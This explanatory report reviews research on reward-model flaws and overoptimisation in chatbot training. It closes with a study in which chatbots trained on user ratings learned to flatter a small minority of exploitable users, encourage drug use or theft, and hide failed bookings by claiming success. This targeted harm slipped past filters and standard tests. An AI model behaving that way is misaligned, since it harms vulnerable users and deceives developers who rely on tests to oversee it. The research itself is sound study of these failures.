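Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on the ratings behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The instruction a rater followed is not part of the input to a reward model trained on both halves. The researchers used several reward models to score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful material out of a chatbot. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, and one trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so in 3.7%. One trained on both did so in 25.1%, a little below the midpoint of the other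 two figures.

Even raters who were not exploitable and followed their instructions perfectly could contribute to a reward model that favoured a harmful answer in a quarter of cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues could detect the problem using a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% for the combined set. A developer can tell from a drop like this that something outside the data is affecting the ratings, but not what it is.

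### Length, formatting and flattery

Reward models can also develop flaws when no group of raters stands out. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for five such flaws: biases toward length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers so that the two answers in each pair differed mainly in one of these features. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of ratings, scored the pairs. People also judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three people judging each pair.

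The reward models' scores conflicted with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted on more than half, so the scores predicted the human choice worse than chance. For lists, they conflicted on only about 15%, because people liked lists too. The preference for lists therefore comes from the raters, and much of the preference for jargon and vagueness comes from the reward models, according to the test of showing raters the high-scoring answer again.

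Small imbalances in the training data may be part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. On the rewritten pairs, adding one of the five features made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (an average correlation of −0.12) but made a reward model considerably more likely to score it higher (+0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn slight patterns in the ratings into much stronger preferences. Jargon is easy to detect and appears in answers on many subjects, so a reward model may learn to rely on it even if raters chose those answers for their content.

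The results for sycophancy are less clear. People and reward models each chose the sycophantic answer roughly half the time, but the models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50%, so the reward models predicted when people would prefer flattery only somewhat better than chance. The human judges were also rating replies to opinions that the researchers had generated, such as the view that modern art is lazy. Cheng and colleagues' participants, who rated advice about personal conflicts, did prefer flattery.

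Some developers replace human raters with chatbots, which could make the bias toward sycophantic answers worse. In the same experiment, three commercial chatbots chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) isolated formatting more strictly, using 200 pairs of answers for each format that were identical except for that format. An unbiased reward model would favour each version about half the time. One open reward model favoured the bold version 95.5% of the time and the list version 68.5% of the time. Human voters have similar preferences, though usually weaker than GPT-4's as a judge. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160.

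Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a padded version of the correct answer more than twice as long. The oldest reward model could not distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one at normal length, but tended to score the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage long answers, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

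All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. They tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding those words to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy on such scores tends to reward it for sounding confident, whether or not it is right.

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models favored the suggestion in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. Three of them, all from the developer Skywork, shared a training process but started from different language models, and their rates were 23.7%, 30.8% and 43.1%. Those differences are hard to attribute to the raters and presumably come from the underlying language models.

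Other flaws seem even less related to anything a rater would want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward models give higher scores to responses with redundant blank space and invented supporting details, and that they inherit some value leanings from the language models they start from. Screening out every exploitable rater would not remove flaws like these.

### Deliberately false ratings

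Some raters may give false ratings on purpose, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can give them a reason to. Zhang and colleagues found that very few one-sided comparisons were enough to change which formatting a reward model favoured. Adding 0.7% to the training data raised how often the model favoured bold text from 57.5% to 88%, and the same share for lists raised how often it favoured them from 51% to 77.5%. The researchers had removed every other example of the format from the data, so these were the only comparisons that involved it. According to work cited by Huang and colleagues, a few hundred false votes can change the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

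## How optimisation amplifies a flaw

A flaw in the reward model doesn't affect anyone until a developer optimises a chatbot's answers against its scores. The harm then depends on the amount of optimisation. If the reward model slightly favours agreement, light training may barely change the chatbot, while heavy training can make flattery its usual answer. Some behaviours become rarer at first and then much more common as optimisation continues.

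### Reweighting the base policy's answers

Shapira and colleagues start from the exact formula for the best policy, which reweights each of the base policy's answers according to its reward:

weight = e^(pressure × reward)

Optimisation pressure is the inverse of the price that the training objective puts on KL divergence, so a price of 0.5 means a pressure of 2. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the pressure, where earlier formulas used it for the price.)

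To see what training does to some behaviour, let g be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. Before training, the behaviour's share of answers is the average of g. After training, it is the average of g × weight over the base policy's answers, divided by the average weight. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in share = covariance(g, weight) / average weight

The covariance of g and the weight is the average of g × weight minus the product of their averages. The average weight is always positive, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight. This holds for any behaviour, including flattery, accuracy and frequent use of lists.

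When an answer either shows a behaviour or doesn't, training multiplies the odds of that behaviour by the average weight of the answers that show it, divided by the average weight of those that don't. On a given prompt, sycophancy therefore grows exactly when the sycophantic answers have a higher average weight than the others.

The size of the change also depends on how common the behaviour was initially. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost no effect if the base policy's answers reflect its knowledge regardless of what the user believes. This protection holds only at moderate optimisation pressure. Suppose the base policy flatters one user in a thousand, and flattering answers score one point more than candid ones. At a pressure of 7, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of about 1,100, and 52% of answers are flattering.

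### When a rare answer reverses the effect

At low pressure, an answer's weight is close to 1 + pressure × reward, so the group of answers with the higher average reward also has the higher average weight. This is why the raters' average bias matters. At high pressure, a group's average weight depends mostly on its few highest-reward answers, so the group with the higher average reward can have the lower average weight.

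Suppose that 10% of the base policy's answers to the café owner flatter her. If every flattering answer scores 1 and every candid one scores 0, more optimisation pressure always produces more flattery. Now suppose that every candid answer scores 0.5. Flattering answers score 0, except for one in twenty that scores 3 because it contains something the reward model badly overrates, such as a run of confident jargon. Flattering answers then average 0.15, well below 0.5, so the reward model seems to favour candour.

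| Pressure | Flattery share if flattery always scores 1 | Flattery share if it scores 0, or rarely 3 | Share of all answers scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 23% | 12% | 6% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% | 44% |
| 4 | 86% | 99% | 99% |

At a pressure of 2, a candid answer has a weight of e^1, or about 2.7. An ordinary flattering answer has a weight of 1, and one with the jargon has a weight of e^6, or about 403. Flattering answers have an average weight of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 403 ≈ 21, so the odds of flattery are 0.1 × 21 to 0.9 × 2.7, a probability of 46%. At a pressure of 0.5, the jargon answer's weight is 4.5. Flattering answers then have an average weight of 1.17, candid answers have a weight of 1.28, and the probability of flattery falls to 9%.

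The effect reverses at a pressure of about 0.8, but jargon answers become more common before that. At 0.5, they have more than tripled, from 0.5% to 1.8%, while total flattery has fallen slightly. A developer who tracked only total flattery would conclude that training was making the chatbot more candid.

Shapira and colleagues also construct the reverse of this example, in which a few corrections score very highly. Light training then increases sycophancy, but heavy training reduces it. They also plotted the scores for three randomly chosen prompts and found that the distributions were skewed to different degrees, but three prompts are too few to show how often a reversal would happen in practice.

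### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection has its own version of the formula. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If there are no ties, that answer wins when the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1). It could be any of the N draws, so

change in share = N × covariance(g, U^(N−1))

A larger N shifts selection towards the highest-scoring answers, much as higher pressure does. But U depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. The jargon answer therefore wins whenever it appears, whether it scores 3 or 300. Under the penalised objective, by contrast, a score of 300 would give it an enormous weight.

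With four draws, the flattering share in the jargon example falls from 10% to 2%, because the draws nearly always include a candid answer, which beats ordinary flattery, and rarely include the jargon. The share returns to 10% with 21 draws and reaches 39% with 100.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on the prompts they had used to measure how often reward models score agreement above correction. They split the prompts by whether a reward model gave agreeing or corrective answers the higher average score, then used that reward model for best-of-N selection on an open language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

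This agreement is partly built in, because the same reward model was used for both the prediction and the selection. However, the prediction was based on answers from a different language model that had been instructed to agree or to correct. The reward model's preference also held for answers written without those instructions.

The study also compared the open model with a PPO-trained version, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. The reason is less clear, because the reward models in the study favoured corrections on most prompts, and a different reward model may have been used to train the PPO version. One pair of models is also weak evidence about training in general.

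### Replacing the raters with a model

The covariance formula takes the scores as given, so it can't show how true quality changes during training unless someone measures true quality at each stage. Collecting enough human ratings for that is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a model in place of the human raters.

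Gao and colleagues treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. After optimising a policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N, they checked the results against the gold scores.

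The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The base policy scores 0. The coefficient a mostly determines how quickly quality improves early on, and b how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

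The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and all the improvement is gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. KL divergence is the square of d, so the improvement is gone at 4 times the peak's divergence for best-of-N and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-N needs a great many draws to overshoot that far, because its KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, grows very slowly with N. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the curve peaks at a divergence of 4, or about 150 draws, and returns to zero at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million draws. In reinforcement learning, the growth in divergence does not slow in this way. Without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

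A developer can't carry a safe KL limit over from best-of-N to reinforcement learning, or the reverse, because reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence both to improve the answers and to make them worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### Larger reward models and more ratings

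Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit. As their size increased, b fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data improved all of them, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

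The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from better answers and gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that a more capable policy might actively manipulate its reward model, in which case their formulas could no longer hold.

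### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the reward model would explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality is normally distributed too, then

expected gain in quality = gain in proxy score × quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

When quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality. The other half point is noise, but the policy's answers never get worse.

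Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model learned to score length highly. The policy then writes even longer answers, beyond the point where extra length helps. The researchers had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where trained policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

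The gold score is itself a reward model's output, which limits what the curves can show about exploitable raters. They can show where the proxy departs from its labels, but not where the labels depart from what people actually want. Gao and colleagues call this second mismatch their main limitation, and give the example of labellers choosing answers that only appear to do what was asked. If the café owner's rater likes flattery, and a reward model learned from ratings like hers is treated as gold, then a rising gold score may only reflect better flattery, and true quality could peak long before the gold score does.

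### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump-shaped curve with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, under seven strengths of KL penalty. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

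Researchers tested DPO alongside two related methods, SLiC and IPO. SLiC stops widening the gap between two answers once it is large enough, while IPO aims for a gap of a fixed size. With all three methods, performance improved and then declined as the policy moved further from the base policy, although IPO was less prone to the decline. When the penalty for moving away from the base policy was weak, performance was often best after only a quarter of the training data.

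Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the hump than for the exact formula.

Policy size mattered much more here than it had for Gao and colleagues. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest, when trained with IPO, hardly did so at all. The two findings are compatible because in DPO the policy itself is fitted to the ratings, as a reward model would be, and larger reward models are harder to exploit. The smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

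Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, a policy's accuracy at predicting the raters' choices had no clear relationship to the quality of its answers.

A similar gap appears with generative reward models, which write out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning, instead of computing a single score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that versions that reason first do consistently better on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a developer trains a policy against them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) credits earlier work with the general distinction between a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test and the quality of the policy it produces. A developer who chooses a reward model by test accuracy alone may therefore end up with a worse policy.

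### How far a given number of ratings can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and prove that

gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that would suit a given prompt.

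One part of the minimum comes from the limit on how far the policy may move from the base policy. If it may move only a short way, it can't concentrate on the best answers, even with full information about which they are. This limit is 2σ when K is 2 and 4σ when K is 8. The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest, and the best of a set of random draws improves only slowly as the set grows.

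If p were 1%, 300,000 comparisons would support a gain of at most 4.17σ, and 600,000 would raise that limit only to 4.33σ. With 300,000 comparisons, setting K above 8.7 could not raise the limit further and would increase the risk of overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose in line with √(log M), which accounted for 97 to 99% of its variation when the labels contained no errors. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well as √(log M), but M and √M fit much worse. Their tests used best-of-N and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers rather than a trained policy.

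Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold reward model's choice. The same pattern appeared, with a slightly looser fit. But these errors were random, unlike those of raters who all like flattery.

Fresh ratings collected during training, by contrast, cover the answers that the policy now gives. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that training in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The 2026 survey reports that Wolf and colleagues found much the same pattern in experiments, where repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation but brought smaller gains each time.

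### When the KL penalty fails

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy away from the declining part of the curve. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, they found that the penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so it worked like stopping training early. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a worse failure, in which the policy gets an enormous proxy reward while hardly moving from the base policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This failure depends on how often the base policy's answers get extreme scores. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial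 returns are an example of a heavy-tailed distribution, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose the policy makes answers that score above some high threshold t more common, so that they form a share 2/t of the total. Each scores at least t, so together they contribute at least 2 points to the average. The cost in KL divergence is roughly the new share times the logarithm of how many times more common these answers have become. Take a heavy tail in which the base policy's share above t is 1/t³, and a light one in which it is e^(−t):

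| Threshold t | New share above it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 0.18 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.027 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.004 | 2.00 |

With the light tail, the answers become so rare at higher thresholds that the KL divergence stays near 2. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises, but the answers' contribution to the average reward does not. The same method works for any target, not just 2 points, so no finite weight on the KL penalty can rule it out.

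In the last row, the policy behaves almost exactly as before in 99.98% of cases. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model and true quality is light-tailed, the policy's answers are on average no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name refers to the loss of everything training was meant to achieve, not to a disaster for the user. They prove that such policies exist but not that training will find them, and they think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together.

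Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality increases without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. This seems to contradict the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error in real reward models is not independent of quality.

In one example, the error in the proxy score averages zero at every level of quality, yet training still fails to improve quality in the end. True quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. An extremely high proxy score is therefore far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an excellent one. As the developer selects for higher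 and higher proxy scores, the average quality of the chosen answers falls back to where it started. Flattery could produce a similar pattern if it raises the scores of mediocre advice more than those of good advice.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed, but the chatbot's texts are more relevant because they are closer to what a real policy would write.

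Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also used an attack algorithm to search for strings that Starling would score too highly. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of more than 13, far less than it could gain from that much divergence in the heavy-tailed case.

The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and its results for two reward models from 2024 or earlier may not hold for current ones. Even a light-tailed reward is not safe if its errors depend on quality. In the café example, the jargon answer never scores more than 3, so catastrophic Goodhart can't occur, but that answer still dominates at an optimisation pressure of 4. Capping the reward also rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but an exploit that scores below the cap can still become more common.

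## How a model learns to target a small minority of users

A chatbot trained on users' own ratings can learn to flatter the few users who reward flattery and be candid with everyone else, if it can distinguish those users by their messages or saved profiles.

### The gain from telling users apart

Suppose many café owners ask a chatbot about risky plans and rate its answers from 1 to 10. The exploitable 2% of owners give 9 to an answer that validates the plan and 4 to honest advice. The others give 2 to validation and 8 to honest advice.

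| What the policy does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 7.92 |
| Validates everyone | 2.14 |
| Validates only the exploitable owners | 8.02 |

Validating everyone would lower the average reward by 5.78 points, so training would discourage it. Validating only the exploitable owners raises the average by 0.10. This gain is small because these owners are rare. But in a conversation with one of them, validation receives 5 points more than honesty, and training can change the policy's answers to messages like theirs without changing its other answers.

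The policy has only the text to go on. If a message comes from an exploitable owner with probability p, validation earns more than honest advice when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 6/11, or about 55%. The policy does not have to calculate p. If exploitable owners write more than 55% of the messages that contain a certain phrase, validation gets higher ratings on average after that phrase, and training makes it more likely there.

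When exploitable users are rare, only a very distinctive cue can pass this threshold. If 2% of owners are exploitable, the cue has to be about 59 times as common among them as among the others. Suppose 90% of exploitable owners write that everybody doubts them. If 1% of the other owners write this too, 65% of the messages containing it come from exploitable owners, and validation earns more reward on average than honest advice. If 2% of the other owners write it, the figure falls to 48%, and honest advice earns more. If half of all owners were exploitable, a cue only 1.2 times as common among them as among the others would be enough.

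### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues simulated exploitable users to test what policies learn from them. Most of their experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta with 8 billion parameters that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in 28 categories, and no run used the same opening twice.

The four settings were therapy, booking, advice and politics. In the therapy setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing. In the booking setting, a hidden software error made every booking fail. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful.

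A language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. This was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct again, but the researchers found it too unrealistic for the advice setting and used GPT-4o-mini there. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained the policy only on these, using KTO. The updated policy then held new conversations, and the cycle began again.

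At first, all the users were exploitable. The average ratings rose in every setting:

| Setting | Behaviour learned | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encouraging drug use, theft or violence | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | Hiding the error, often by claiming success | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice | Leaving out the bad consequences | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | Endorsing the user's views, however extreme | 6.76 | 9.62 |

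The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. One simulated user, a chef who had survived a heroin overdose, was thinking of taking a small dose before a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot called this a great idea. Another, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was considering selling medication from her pharmacy, and the chatbot advised her how to avoid being noticed.

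This outcome was not guaranteed, even with exploitable users. KTO can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, and the original chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO used small differences between mostly harmless answers to push the policy further in the direction users preferred.

Harmful behaviour also increased significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although the researchers tuned the training less for them. Early experiments with a form of expert iteration, which trains only on the best conversations, gave similar results, but the models learned more slowly and less reliably.

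### Training with 2% exploitable users

Therapy users are unlikely to all want encouragement to do something harmful, so Williams and colleagues also trained policies on mixed groups of users in that setting. Each user had a profile, like the memory some chatbots keep. The profiles of exploitable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested that the users were independent. The rating model also got different instructions for the two groups. In conversations about overspending, for example, exploitable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision, and the others wanted it to tell them not to overspend.

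Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the policy learned to encourage harm in conversations with them, while giving appropriate answers to nearly everyone else. One example used two versions of a restaurant owner who kept losing his temper with his staff and his wife. Both had the same history and sent the same message, but they had different character traits. The chatbot offered to help the version who was open to feedback explore the causes of his anger. It told the suggestible version to yell more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

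The average ratings show how the policies treated each group:

| Policy | Rating from exploitable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with only exploitable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% exploitable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The policy trained with only exploitable users apparently learned to validate everyone, and other users rated it very low. The policy trained with 2% exploitable users improved its ratings from both groups. These ratings are close to those in the café example, where exploitable users also rated validation far above honesty and other users rated it far below.

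In a post about the study, Williams and colleagues report that exploitable users received almost the same amount of harmful behaviour whatever their share of the group. But when only 2% of users were exploitable, those users' ratings rose about half as much as when all users were, which suggests a weaker effect. Both may be true, because the harm measure counts the share of conversations that pass a threshold. A mild endorsement of drug use could pass it and still please the user less than an enthusiastic one.

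In a population with 2% exploitable users, a developer watching the average rating would have seen only an improvement, from 6.74 to 7.13. Exploitable users account for 0.04 points of that 0.39-point increase. The rest comes from other users, who rated the trained chatbot slightly higher than the original.

Williams and colleagues argue that the number of conversations with exploitable users probably matters more than their share of all conversations. They point out that a language model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. If a service collected a million rated conversations and 2% came from exploitable users, it would have 20,000 such conversations. At 0.1% it would have 1,000, which might still be enough to learn from. But the smaller the share, the more distinctive a cue must be. At 0.1%, with the ratings in the café example, a cue would have to be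 about 1,200 times as common among exploitable users as among others.

### How the policy recognises exploitable users

A profile that describes a user as gullible makes it easy for the model to recognize that user as exploitable. After reviewers raised this concern, Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with half of the users exploitable.

In one test, the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour. Exploitable users had items such as a lucky red armband, and the others had items such as a blue stress ball. The policy learned to encourage harm when talking to users who liked red, and it did so faster than with profiles that described users as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. Apparently, any trait that correlates with exploitable ratings can serve as a cue, even one unrelated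 to why a user is exploitable.

Other tests removed the profile. When the two groups' opening messages differed fairly clearly, the policy again learned faster than with the gullible profiles. When the differences were subtle, it struggled to distinguish the groups from one message but did better after a second. In the hardest test, both groups started with identical messages, so only the user's reply could show which group she belonged to. The policy then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The researchers estimate that their harm measure could not have gone above about 90% in this test, so the 75% is closer to the maximum than it appears.

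The half-and-half mix made these tests much easier than real use. A policy with those two rates is 3.75 times as likely to encourage harm with an exploitable user as with anyone else. With the ratings in the café example, such a policy gains 1.28 points over honest advice when half of the users are exploitable, but loses 1.10 points when 2% are. Training on a population with few exploitable users would therefore discourage such imprecise targeting. Williams and colleagues also expect the two rates to depend on the mix. The policy did target accurately in the 2% experiment, but the user profiles there described the relevant trait openly.

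Real chatbots might get information as revealing as these profiles. Williams and colleagues say the profiles partly stood in for what a chatbot could learn about a user over a very long conversation. Someone who has exchanged hundreds of messages with a chatbot may have repeatedly shown how she reacts to praise and criticism.

The outcome resembles a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Ordinary training on user ratings created this one, whereas attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose. When a user without a profile asked whether to try methamphetamine, the trained chatbot advised strongly against it. When the researchers added a profile with only two traits, dependence on the chatbot and absolute trust in it, the chatbot recommended the drug. Williams and colleagues point out that this is also a form of personalisation, which companies usually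 present as a benefit. A user could accidentally train such a backdoor for her own profile through the answers she rewards.

### Safety data and filtering

The researchers tried two ways to keep the benefits of training on user ratings without the harm. One was to mix safety data into every round of training. They used two public comparison datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and labelled the preferred answers as good examples and the rejected ones as bad. This slightly reduced harm in some settings but had little effect overall, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. A likely reason is that a policy can learn to answer the safety prompts well and still encourage harm when a message resembles those of exploitable users.

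The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of this filter. One used a short prompt asking whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully, and another used a long list of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2, roughly the untrained chatbot's level in the therapy setting. A fourth added harmful conversations to the bad examples instead of discarding them.

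Filtering often reduced harm, but no version of the filter was clearly the best, and using the 1-to-5 score together with the extra bad examples did not provide the benefits of both. The filter failed for different reasons in different settings.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter correctly removed most of the harmful conversations, and in therapy it eventually rejected almost all of them. Yet the policy kept producing the kind of answers that the filter rejected. Some mildly harmful answers got through, and users rated these above harmless ones. Williams and colleagues think the policy extrapolated from these differences in ratings to much worse behaviour. After training with a filter, for example, the chatbot agreed with a truck driver that smoking might be a necessary tool for his job.

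If this explanation is right, a developer who wanted to make a set of ratings safe would have to delete the harmful answers and also make sure that users did not consistently prefer slightly worse answers among the rest. Such a preference is much harder to check for than harmful answers, because each answer may look acceptable by itself.

In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed much of the harmful behaviour. It stopped the booking assistant from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but was worried about reading subtitles. The assistant hid the error, agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but might never have found out that the assistant gave this advice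 to hide a software failure.

The filter missed this even though its input included the failed booking attempt and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study he co-led, Carroll (2024) compared the problem to whack-a-mole. As long as user ratings reward manipulation, a developer who blocks one form of it may get another that is harder to detect. After the talk, a listener asked whether a model could identify exploitable users so that a developer could leave them out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the trained policy's written reasoning sometimes named the relevant traits, but he had not tested it.

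### Tests that miss targeted harm

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through a standard toxicity test and two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. One sycophancy test measures how much a chatbot's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. The other measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user says she likes, dislikes or wrote it. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

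| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original. This makes sense if its harmful behaviour depends on a cue, because the test questions don't contain one. Replying to a reader of the post, one of the researchers guessed that adding the cue to the test questions would produce much worse scores. A developer could do that only if she knew or suspected what the cue was.

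Adding safety data to the training made the problem harder to notice. The therapy model trained with this data scored better than the original on all three tests, but it still encouraged harm in therapy conversations. A developer who checked these scores would think the data had fixed the problem.

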